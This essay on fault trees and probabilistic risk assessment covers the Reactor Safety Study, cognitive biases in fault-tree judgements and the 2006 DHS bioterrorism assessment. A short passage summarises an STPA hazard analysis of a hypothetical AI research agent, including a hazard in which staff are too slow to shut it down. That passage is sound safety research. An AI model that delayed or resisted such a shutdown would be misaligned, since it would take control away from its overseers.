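| Each rod fails independently, once in 10,000 times | 1 in a trillion |
| When one rod fails, the others fail too 1 per cent of the time | 1 in a million |
| The study's estimate, the geometric mean of these two | 1 in a billion |

The geometric mean of the two figures is the square root of their product. Their ordinary average is one in two million, 500 times the geometric mean. The team had no evidence for preferring one average to the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They considered the lower figure absurd and would have preferred a range to a single number.

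Operating experience allowed a rough check of the estimate for the whole shutdown system. NRC staff had found one case, at a German reactor, where a test showed the system would not have worked. From this case and 659 reactor-years of operation, Lewis and colleagues put the chance of failure at about 6 in 100,000 each time a reactor needed to shut down, four to five times the study's estimate. So the error was much smaller than the method might suggest, though a rate based on a single failure is very uncertain.

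### The Lewis review

Lewis and colleagues concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. They credited the study with mapping many accident paths, making the discussion of reactor safety more rational and providing the most complete picture of accident probabilities then available. They rejected the idea that fault trees are fundamentally flawed, because a fault tree is only an application of logic.

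They couldn't tell whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. They thought its uncertainty factor of 5 was too small but declined to offer a replacement. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis replied "That's exactly right" when asked if the findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were.

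The team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident and often chose cautious values out of regulatory habit, which raised its estimate. It also missed accident paths and common causes, which lowered the estimate. Lewis and colleagues saw no way to work out which errors were larger.

The NRC had argued in the study that, because its approach was systematic, the team was unlikely to have overlooked an accident important enough to change the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues replied that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts should show that what they omitted is small. The group disagreed about whether Rasmussen's team had done so. Some members thought unknown paths would at most multiply the risk by a small number, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever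 show with much confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by operating experience.

Common causes made this problem worse. The team had dropped accident paths that looked too improbable to matter, to keep the work manageable. But a single fire or earthquake can cause several improbable failures at once, so a path could look negligible just because the team had treated its failures as independent.

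Science Applications, Inc., an industry contractor, disagreed about the direction of the error but agreed that the study understated its uncertainty. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

The NRC responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared the risk from reactors favourably with the risks from car crashes, hurricanes and meteorites. It also no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, and told its staff that they could use the study's probabilities to compare designs but not as the main basis for any decision.

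Comparisons are easier because many errors affect both of the things being compared. If an analyst overestimates the reliability of every pump by the same factor, the better of two cooling systems will usually still look better. Errors don't cancel in this way when someone has to decide whether a single figure is above or below a fixed threshold. An observer might therefore have good reason to say that Nora is closer to the island than she was in March, but no reliable way to tell whether she has passed the point at which to act.

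### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the final study, a worker accidentally started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the plant had broken the rules on keeping their cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all 11 valves that kept the pressure low, and only a small pump designed for another purpose was supplying cooling water. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

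Lewis and colleagues found that a reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. In an appendix, Rasmussen's team calculated a chance of about one in 300 that the fire would have led to a core melt. They assumed that the last four valves failed at random, after five and a half hours on average, which implied a 63 per cent chance that they would fail before then. In fact the valves failed because they had used up their shared supply of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that has just driven 250 miles on a full tank has about one chance in seven of driving 500 miles on the next.

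The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania happened on 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's policy statement. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. This was a small leak made worse by human error, a combination that the study had ranked above large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect that ranking.

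The accident restored the study's reputation. The NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident". A study that traces thousands of paths will contain something similar to most accidents, so some caution is appropriate. But the ranking was a more specific prediction, and it contradicted what regulators believed at the time.

The fire at Browns Ferry exposed a branch that the analysts had neglected, while the accident at Three Mile Island involved one that they had drawn but the regulator had not acted on. More data on pump failures would not have helped in either case. Psychologists were already testing how well people notice missing branches.

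### Predicted and observed core melts

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's central estimate, about one core melt should have occurred in that time. There have been five, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, not counting some smaller accidents at early reactors.

How strongly this counts against the estimate depends on whether Fukushima is treated as three melts or one accident. If melts occur independently and one is expected, the chance of five or more is about 0.4 per cent, which would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. But a single tsunami struck all three Fukushima reactors, so those melts were not independent. Treating Fukushima as one accident brings the total to three, and the chance of three or more is about 8 per cent. The observed rate is about one in 7,000 reactor-years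 on that count, or one in 4,000 if each reactor counts separately. Both rates are higher than the central estimate but roughly within the study's range.

One objection to this comparison is that the record mixes reactor designs and periods. Rasmussen's team never studied Chernobyl's Soviet design, and the NRC also warned in 1975 against applying the estimate to the reactors of the year 2000, which it expected to be safer. The United States alone has had one melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The study's estimate implies a chance of a little over one in five of at least one melt in that time, so the American record doesn't contradict it.

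The American record can't confirm it either. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any true rate between about one per 900 and one per 200,000 reactor-years. Limiting the sample to similar reactors makes the comparison fairer but leaves too few accidents to test the estimate.

The study itself also applied the results from two plants to about 100 reactors. Lewis and colleagues noted that many American reactors in 1975 lacked an automatic pump shut-off that the study's calculation relied on. At the plant used in that calculation, the device made a core melt after a failed shutdown ten times less likely.

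Fukushima is also harder to dismiss than Chernobyl because its reactors were of a general type that the study covered, and an earthquake and a tsunami caused the accident. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced by the study's conclusion that earthquakes added little to the risk, and they listed tsunamis among the common causes that plants needed to withstand.

### Accidents in which every part works

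Another objection, from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is that trees of component failures miss accidents in which every component works as designed. Suppose a house has a smoke detector that cuts the power, to stop a fire from spreading through the wiring, and an electric front door that stays locked when the power is off, to keep burglars out. If a fire starts, the detector cuts the power and the family can't get out. Neither device has failed, so an analyst who lists the ways each one can break will not find the problem.

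Leveson's alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, looks for ways in which each command could be unsafe, and works out what might cause those unsafe commands. In the third stage, the analyst considers four possibilities for every command. For the detector's command to cut the power, they might be:

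- The command is missing: the detector leaves the power on while the wiring burns.
- The command itself causes a hazard: the detector cuts the power while people are behind the electric lock.
- The timing or order is wrong: the detector cuts the power before the door has unlocked.
- The duration is wrong: the power comes back on before the fire is out.

The second and third possibilities reveal the problem with the door, even though no device has failed.

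Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. He started from 18 hazards, followed one of them, and examined four unsafe commands in detail, including one in which staff are too slow to shut the system down. Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of existing safety measures.

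Mylius compared STPA with the workshops and expert discussions that AI companies describe in their safety policies. Mylius did not draw a fault tree for the same system, so the work doesn't show that STPA finds more than a careful fault-tree analysis would. Some practical evidence for STPA comes from a pilot study at Google, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

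STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether a risk is above a threshold. It also needs a diagram of who controls what. A company can draw one for its own systems, but a father watching his daughter, or a monitor watching a stranger, would have to guess at most of it.

### What fault trees are still good for

A fault tree can easily represent the electric door accident once someone has thought of it. "The family can't get out" would be an AND node with two leaves, "the power is off" and "the door locks without power". But an analyst searching for broken parts has no reason to think of this accident. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against the way analysts look for leaves.

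Lewis and colleagues had already conceded a related weakness, that a tree of yes-or-no conditions only roughly represents things that vary in degree or timing. A valve can leak instead of being open or shut, and a fire can be small or large, early or late. Such a tree also represents a half-learned skill only roughly.

Defenders of probabilistic assessment mostly value it for finding weak points. The NRC's 2011 history says that fault trees were good at revealing unexpected vulnerabilities, but that their odds for a core melt were realistic only with enough data and imagination. Designers still use them this way. In *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety documentation for a reactor planned for Britain, EDF Energy says that probabilistic studies during design helped produce a well-balanced plant. The document also gives an overall frequency of core damage, the kind of figure the NRC declined to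 rely on in 1979.

Regulators rarely depend on such a figure alone. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident seems. For example, a plant may have to survive the failure of any single pump. They recommend the same combination for AI, but warn that firm guarantees will be hard to give because developers don't fully understand how their models work.

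They also warn against treating a model's score on a capability test as a measure of risk. The score is one input to a calculation that must also include who might use the model, against what target and by what path. In their view, published attempts at such calculations for AI tend to neglect how one step's probability depends on another's, the same kind of dependence that made the third pump almost useless.

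## Experiments on what people leave out of a fault tree

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment in which they removed whole branches from a fault tree for a car that won't start and tested whether people noticed. They give the instructions and results in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a paper on how people judge risks.

### A car that won't start

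The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Specific causes, such as lights left on with the engine off, appeared under these branches. A seventh branch was labelled only "all other problems". One group of college students saw this tree, and two other groups saw versions that lacked three of the six branches.

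All participants considered 100 trips, each delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. The estimates had to add up to 100. The instructions included a warning that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

A student who noticed that the ignition system was missing should have counted ignition failures under "all other problems". Students with the full tree gave 7.8 per cent to that branch and 39 per cent to the three branches missing from the first pruned tree, so the group with the first pruned tree should have given "all other problems" about 46.8 per cent. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

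| Who judged which tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first pruned group answered almost as if starters and ignition systems did not exist. Scaling the full-tree group's answers for the four remaining branches up to total 100 gives 43 for the battery, 32 for fuel, 12 for the engine and 13 for everything else. The pruned group's answers were 43, 31, 12 and 14. These students attributed 86 per cent of failures to the three named branches, while students with the full tree attributed 53 per cent to them.

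A second study repeated the result and, more worryingly, found that people who saw a pruned tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. The missing branches therefore lowered the estimate for the event at the top of the tree, as well as changing how people divided that estimate among the causes.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better. The mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same pruned tree. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased and still did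 not adjust fully.

The "right" shares in the table come from the judgements of people who saw the full tree rather than from records of real breakdowns. Those judgements could also be wrong. Mechanics with the full tree blamed the battery for 41 per cent of failures, while students blamed it for 26 per cent. The experiment shows that changing the tree changes people's estimates, but not which tree makes them more accurate.

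### Forgetting, filing and trust

The students may have given "all other problems" a small share without forgetting any causes. They might have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the important causes, which would make a small share reasonable. Or they might have counted the missing causes under other branches. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people redefine the branches that remain. A student who sees no branch for the starting system might count a corroded cable between the battery and the starter as a battery problem.

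Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations against the original one, availability (the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind). They tested trust by varying how credible the tree's cover story was, availability by watching people come up with causes, and filing by watching people sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse. Trust explained none of the shortfall, even though people had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like.

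Clearer labels should therefore remove part of the error, but a warning that the tree may be incomplete probably won't do much, since the 1978 instructions already contained one. People seem to need help thinking of the missing causes. Trust might still matter more at work than in the laboratory, since an engineer may be reluctant to question a tree that a senior colleague has signed.

Slovic and colleagues also collected real cases in which experts overlooked a path to disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Flood engineers did not foresee that people would feel safe behind dams and levees and build more on the flood plain. Floods became rarer, but each did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. A fault tree could list every way a levee might break and still leave out the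 new building that made floods more damaging.

Experts are also too sure of the numbers they do give. Researchers asked seven internationally known engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and to give a range with a 50 per cent chance of containing the true value. None of the seven ranges contained it. In other experiments, between 20 and 50 per cent of true values fell outside ranges that people had set to miss only 2 per cent. According to Slovic and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study set its confidence bounds by the same procedure. An analyst who runs a tree once with the lowest plausible values and once with the highest will therefore often get a range that is too narrow, even when every branch is present.

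### Splitting a branch makes it seem likelier

In the car experiment, people assigned less probability to causes when a general category replaced them. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes an explanation for the wider pattern, which is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", but people usually judge the longer description to be more likely.

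The theory gives each description A an amount of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true and not its alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A splits into the parts A₁ and A₂, the event stays the same but its support usually grows:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose a driver's support is 4 for the battery, 3 for the fuel system and 1 for all other problems. The last category then gets 1/8, or about 13 per cent. Now suppose someone splits that category into the starter (2), the ignition (2) and anything else (1), without telling the driver anything new about the car. The three parts together get 5/12, or about 42 per cent, and the battery falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

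Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that splitting the event in question raised its judged probability and splitting the alternative lowered it. When there were only two possibilities, people's judgements of their probabilities added up to 100 per cent, but with more than two, separate judgements tended to add up to more.

People may take an item on a list, such as electrocution, as a hint that the experimenter thinks it matters. To avoid giving such a hint, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

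The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. The car experiment asked about frequencies ("out of every 100"), so analysts who put probabilities on a tree could be even more sensitive to how it's divided. Psychologists have since found that listing untypical examples can lower an estimate instead of raising it. "A mouse's nest in the air filter, or any other problem" might sound less likely than "a problem". An analyst therefore can't correct for the effect with a standard discount.

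Nora's father could have the same difficulty at his OR node. If he replaces "get a lift" with "get a lift from the neighbour, the postman, a fisherman or anyone else", he will probably think a lift more likely. His new estimate may be better, because he may have forgotten the postman, or it may be too high, because people find it hard to give very small numbers. Ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give Nora about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the island. If her father puts each route at 5 per cent because he is reluctant to go lower, he gets about 40 per cent.

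### Two opposite errors about chains of steps

AND nodes cause different mistakes, and the direction depends on whether people judge the whole chain at once or multiply its steps.

In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a series of events. For example, the choice might be between drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red and drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that is 90 per cent red. The series is slightly less likely, at 0.9⁷ = 48 per cent, but the 90 per cent makes it tempting. Bar-Hillel's results supported the hypothesis that people's estimates stay too close to the probability of a single event in the series, so they overestimate the chance that every event happens and underestimate the chance that at least one does.

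Five independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give Nora a 41 per cent chance that at least one works. Her dinghy plan has the same chance, because all four of its steps must succeed at 80 per cent each. If her father's guesses for the overall chances stay near 80 per cent for the dinghy plan and 10 per cent for the five routes, he will worry too much about the dinghy and too little about the routes.

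The size of the error seems to depend on the task. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeated or unique, whether one caused another, and whether people answered in percentages or in chances. Her results suggest that people use different strategies in different situations.

Listing the steps and multiplying their probabilities, which might seem to correct this error, can produce the opposite one. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which makes his overall chance at most 0.5⁶, or about 2 per cent. Trump won, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver as later admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

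An unlikely event can happen without the forecast having been bad, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2016. His better evidence came from the middle of the race. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. Yudkowsky named the pattern the "multiple-stage fallacy" and gave three causes:

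- The analyst judges each stage separately, without asking what success at the earlier stages would reveal.
- The analyst forgets that there may be other routes, so that some stages aren't necessary.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so a longer list gives a smaller product.

Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this fight never took place, because Trump had already won enough delegates in the fifth stage. The preference for middling probabilities can distort an estimate as much. An analyst who never gives a step more than 80 per cent will give any ten-step plan at most an 11 per cent chance, even if every step is nearly certain. Yudkowsky adds that someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

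A numerical example illustrates the first cause. Suppose half of all thirteen-year-olds are resourceful and succeed at each dinghy step nine times in ten, while the other half succeed once in ten. Nora's father doesn't know which group she is in, so he gives each step a 50 per cent chance. But if she gets the key, she is probably resourceful, and he should give the next step a higher chance.

| Step | Judged on its own | Judged after success at the earlier steps |
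|---|---|---|
| Get the key | 50% | 50% |
| Rig the sail | 50% | 82% |
| Launch the boat | 50% | 89% |
| Steer it | 50% | 90% |
| All four | 6% | 33% |

The last column uses conditional probabilities, which are chances worked out on the assumption that something else has already happened. If k, r, l and s stand for success at the four steps in the table, then, whether or not the steps are independent,

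P(k ∧ r ∧ l ∧ s) = P(k) × P(r | k) × P(l | k ∧ r) × P(s | k ∧ r ∧ l),

where the bar means "given". An equation of this form holds for any chain of steps, so multiplying stages is not a mistake in itself. An analyst who judges the conditional probabilities properly gets the right chance for the chain, and can add any other routes separately.

The software engineer Jeff Kaufman replied similarly. Yudkowsky had singled out his estimate that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would probably fail. Kaufman answered that all his probabilities were already conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the comments on the post, one reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered the top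 forecasters using the method all the time.

However, conditional probabilities are hard to judge. Another reader noted that Kaufman gave the freezing stages only about a 3 per cent chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also change most of the later estimates. Few people could imagine that world in enough detail to revise about 30 probabilities. Neither side counts how often multiplied forecasts turn out too low, so Yudkowsky's evidence doesn't fully support his advice to avoid the method. His list of causes is still a useful check on any long chain of AND steps, including those that expert panels use to estimate risks from AI.

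Dividing a step more finely makes the problem worse. Suppose Nora has an 80 per cent chance of rigging the sail, and rigging consists of three equally hard tasks. Her chance of completing each task, given success at the earlier ones, must then be about 93 per cent. An analyst who cautiously gives each task 80 per cent will estimate her overall chance at 51 per cent. Extra detail under an AND node therefore tends to lower the estimate for the goal, while under an OR node it tends to raise it.

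### The denominator of a coverage figure

Coverage has the same weakness even when nobody estimates a probability. The simplest coverage figure is the number of leaves a person holds divided by the total number in the tree, so it depends on who drew the tree and how finely they divided it. Suppose Nora has the key and can rig and launch the dinghy but not steer it, and her father watches only that branch.

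| How her father draws the dinghy branch | Leaves held | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Four leaves, as before | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Steering split into four skills | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Rigging split into three tasks | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Steering forgotten | 3 of 3 | 100% |

Nora's abilities are the same in every row, but an alarm set at 80 per cent would go off in the last two rows and not in the first two. The differences could depend on who draws up the list. A father who sails could easily list four parts of steering, while one who has never sailed might forget steering altogether. An analyst could also split the skills Nora lacks to get a reassuring figure, or the skills she has to get an alarming one.

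Weights would help with the splitting, but not with requirements that nobody has remembered. If the four steering skills share the weight that steering had as a single leaf, coverage stays at 75 per cent however many parts her father lists. But someone has to choose the weights, and in the car experiment students attributed either 26 or 43 per cent of failures to the battery, depending on which other branches they could see.

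Her father could instead draw the tree once and never change it. A rise from two leaves to three would then reflect something Nora had learned or obtained, and he could compare April with March. But he couldn't correct the tree later. Suppose he remembers in May that she must also know how to bail out water, and she doesn't. Adding it would lower her coverage from 75 to 60 per cent, though she had forgotten nothing. Two observers with separate trees, such as a company and its regulator, also couldn't compare their percentages or share a threshold.

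Counting the fewest leaves still missing has the same problem, because splitting steering into four skills raises the count along the dinghy branch from one to four. The yes-or-no answer at the top of the tree is more robust, because splitting a leaf never changes whether Nora can reach the island, provided the parts together are equivalent to the original leaf. But that answer becomes yes only when she can already make the trip, which is too late for a warning.

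## The US bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated the risk of terrorist attacks with biological agents using event trees, the method Rasmussen's team had used for reactors. Unlike a pump, which fails for physical reasons, an attacker can watch what the defenders do and change plans.

A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments to guide spending on biodefence. DHS hired the contractor Battelle to build the model and asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review it. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way DHS had modelled terrorists' behaviour.

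### Seventeen stages

The review's chapter on the method, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, describes an event tree with 17 stages. Each stage was a decision by the attacker or the defenders, with at least two possible outcomes. A path takes one outcome from each stage, and the probability of each outcome could depend on what had happened earlier. As with the water heater, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path. For each of 28 agents, the analysts multiplied each path's probability by the deaths they expected from it, then added the results to get the risk. In theory a single agent could have 350 million paths, but many attempts ended early, so the largest tree had 192,928 paths and one of the smaller ones had 1,184. A typical path had a probability of about one in ten billion.

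Groups of experts supplied the probabilities, agreeing on an expected value for each outcome and apparently also on a range. The analysts turned each answer into a distribution of possible probabilities. They then drew one value from each distribution and calculated the whole tree, repeating these two steps 500 times. They divided every result by the total risk from all 28 agents, so that the published averages added up to 1.

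### Complexity, precision and a missing scale

The National Research Council's committee argued that the 500 rounds were unnecessary. Suppose an expert thinks a door has either a 20 or a 60 per cent chance of being unlocked, and finds the two equally plausible. To work out how likely the door is to be unlocked, an analyst needs only the average, 40 per cent. More generally, if outcome i has an uncertain probability ξᵢ and leads to consequences with the distribution fᵢ(x), the overall distribution is

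f(x) = E(ξ₁) f₁(x) + … + E(ξₙ) fₙ(x),

where E means the average. The committee therefore advised DHS to ask experts for single probabilities.

In a rebuttal of the draft review, DHS (2008) argued that leaders needed to see how uncertain the estimates were, and that without the spread they would have accepted a simple ranking as sound. Both sides have a point, because the average shows how likely an event is, while the spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. The committee's shortcut also needs care when a path has several steps, because if an expert has the same doubt about every step, multiplying the averages underestimates the chance of completing them all. This happened in the earlier example, where Nora's father didn't know how resourceful she was.

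The committee also said that the models of disease spread were too detailed for the available data, which made their results look more precise than they were. DHS replied that the committee had reviewed a model proposed for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents.

Dividing by the total also meant that readers could compare the risks but not tell how large any of them was. If defenders found a way to cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published numbers would change. DHS said that its White House customers had asked for relative risks, and that the division could be undone at the "push of a button".

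One formula in the assessment was meant to give the expected number of successes in a row, counting the first, when each further attempt succeeds with probability λ. The correct answer is 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. The assessment's formula gives 1.25, and the contractor's replacement gives 91. DHS accepted that the formula was wrong but showed that the error cancelled out when every result was divided by the total. It disputed the committee's other claims of mathematical error.

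### Two doors to one room

The committee's most important objection would remain even if the arithmetic were perfect. Suppose a burglar has time to try only one of a room's two doors. An attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time at the front door and 30 per cent at the back. Experts tell the owner that burglars choose the front door 80 per cent of the time, so the owner's event tree gives a break-in chance of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 54 per cent. The owner can buy new locks, each of which cuts the chance of getting through its door to 5 per cent.

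| Doors with a new lock | Break-in chance if the choice stays at 80 to 20 | Break-in chance if the burglar picks the weaker door |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 60% |
| Front only | 10% | 30% |
| Back only | 49% | 60% |
| Both | 5% | 5% |

The experts' figure of 80 per cent applies to burglars who faced the old front door, which they chose because it was easier to get through. If a new lock changes that, a burglar who can see the lock will go to the back. The probability of choosing the front door therefore depends on the owner's defences, and an analyst who keeps it fixed will misjudge any change to them. In the table, the fixed figure overstates the benefit of the first lock and understates that of the second. Once the front is secure, a lock on the back door appears to lower the risk by 5 percentage points, but the reduction is 25 points against a burglar who can see the locks.

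Let s₁ and s₂ be the chances of getting through the two doors, and q the chance that the burglar chooses the first. The event tree holds q fixed and gives a chance of success of qs₁ + (1 − q)s₂. A burglar who picks the better door succeeds with probability max(s₁, s₂). Schneier's OR node also assumes that the attacker picks the best option, which is why raising the safe-owner's pay made threats the cheapest attack.

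The committee concluded that the analysis should calculate the probabilities of an attacker's decisions instead of taking them from experts in advance. It noted that if scientists revised their view of how harmful an agent was, the assessment's probability that terrorists would choose it would not change.

DHS replied that its experts, who came from the intelligence agencies, had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. One member of the committee had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. If they did, the 80 per cent would better describe burglars who face the present doors, but the owner would still have to ask the experts again before judging a new lock. DHS would have thousands of probabilities to revise.

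Members of the committee also made a weaker argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote that multiplying many small probabilities makes a threat look insignificant, and that the method would therefore have dismissed the attacks of 11 September 2001. But after multiplying the probabilities along each path, an analyst adds the results for all the paths. If a burglar is certain to enter through one of 100 equally likely windows, each path has a probability of 1 per cent and the total is still 100 per cent.

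### Trees in which the attacker decides

A later chapter of the review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, describes three alternatives. The simplest is a decision tree. Wherever the attacker makes a choice, the analyst replaces the chance node with a decision node and assumes the attacker takes the branch with the highest expected damage. Luck and the defenders' actions remain chance events because the attacker doesn't control them. The committee expected DHS to be able to build this model fairly quickly from the existing tree.

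The second alternative also lets the defenders choose. They invest first, the attacker sees the investments and picks an attack, and the defenders then limit the damage with whatever they have bought. If d is the investment, a the attack and m the response, the analyst looks for

min over d, max over a, min over m, of damage(d, a, m).

In the room example, d might be whether to fit two locks or one lock with an alarm, a might be the choice of door, and m might be the owner's response to the break-in. The third alternative uses game theory and allows for uncertain damage. The analyst generates many random versions of the table of outcomes and counts how often each choice is best, so an option that comes a close second on average isn't overlooked.

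DHS objected that such models assume attackers know which choices will do the most damage. Even the US government could not always predict this, and terrorists were unlikely to have better models. An analyst would need to know how much damage the attackers *believed* each choice would cause, and DHS had no such data. In the two-door example, a burglar who hasn't noticed the back door will keep trying the newly locked front door and succeed 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a break-in after the first lock could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent, and the event tree's estimate of 10 per cent might be close. The National Research Council's committee acknowledged that planning against the worst attack is very conservative, but considered it good management. It also warned that perhaps none of the three models was enough on its own.

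### The committee's advice and DHS's response

An interim report in 2007 had called the method "adequate but incomplete". In the final review, the National Research Council told DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the problems. The committee thought the rankings were probably biased, by an amount nobody could assess. It also advised DHS not to extend the assessment in its current form to chemical or radioactive threats.

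This went further than the response to the reactor study, whose probabilities regulators could still use to compare designs. Unlike a ranking of reactor designs, a ranking of attacks can become outdated when officials act on it. They spend money defending against the attacks at the top, which makes those attacks harder and gives attackers a reason to choose one further down.

DHS found most of the recommendations useful but rejected the advice to stop using the results. It pointed to a simpler analysis it had run in parallel, which agreed with 75 to 80 per cent of the event tree's priorities. That agreement is some evidence that the arithmetic was sound, but both analyses could rest on the same mistaken assumptions about what attackers want.

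For the 2008 assessment, DHS corrected the formula for repeated successes and added indirect economic, environmental and agricultural losses. The results were still relative, but DHS now calculated them using an approach that a committee member had helped to develop. It planned to start studying decision models in the 2009 financial year. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes made for 2008 would have altered the committee's verdict.

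### The exchange that followed

Most of the people who argued about the method in journals over the next three years had taken part in the review or the rebuttal. Gregory Parnell had chaired the committee, and Gerald Brown had been a member. On the other side, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had written a technical note for DHS's rebuttal, and Steven Bennett had managed the assessment.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, pointed out that governments and businesses had relied on probabilistic analysis for more than 30 years, though they acknowledged that its use for terrorism was new and controversial. A longer defence followed from Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They proposed expected losses as a first indicator of risk:

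risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, so probabilities for terrorists and storms are not fundamentally different. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks human choices can't have probabilities. The owner of a room doesn't know which door a burglar will try, but still has to act on an estimate. They also called adaptation by attackers a major challenge and suggested game theory as one tool for dealing with it, so the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) presents the disagreement as a choice between modelling a terrorist's decisions as uncertainties for the defender and modelling them as decisions by the attacker.

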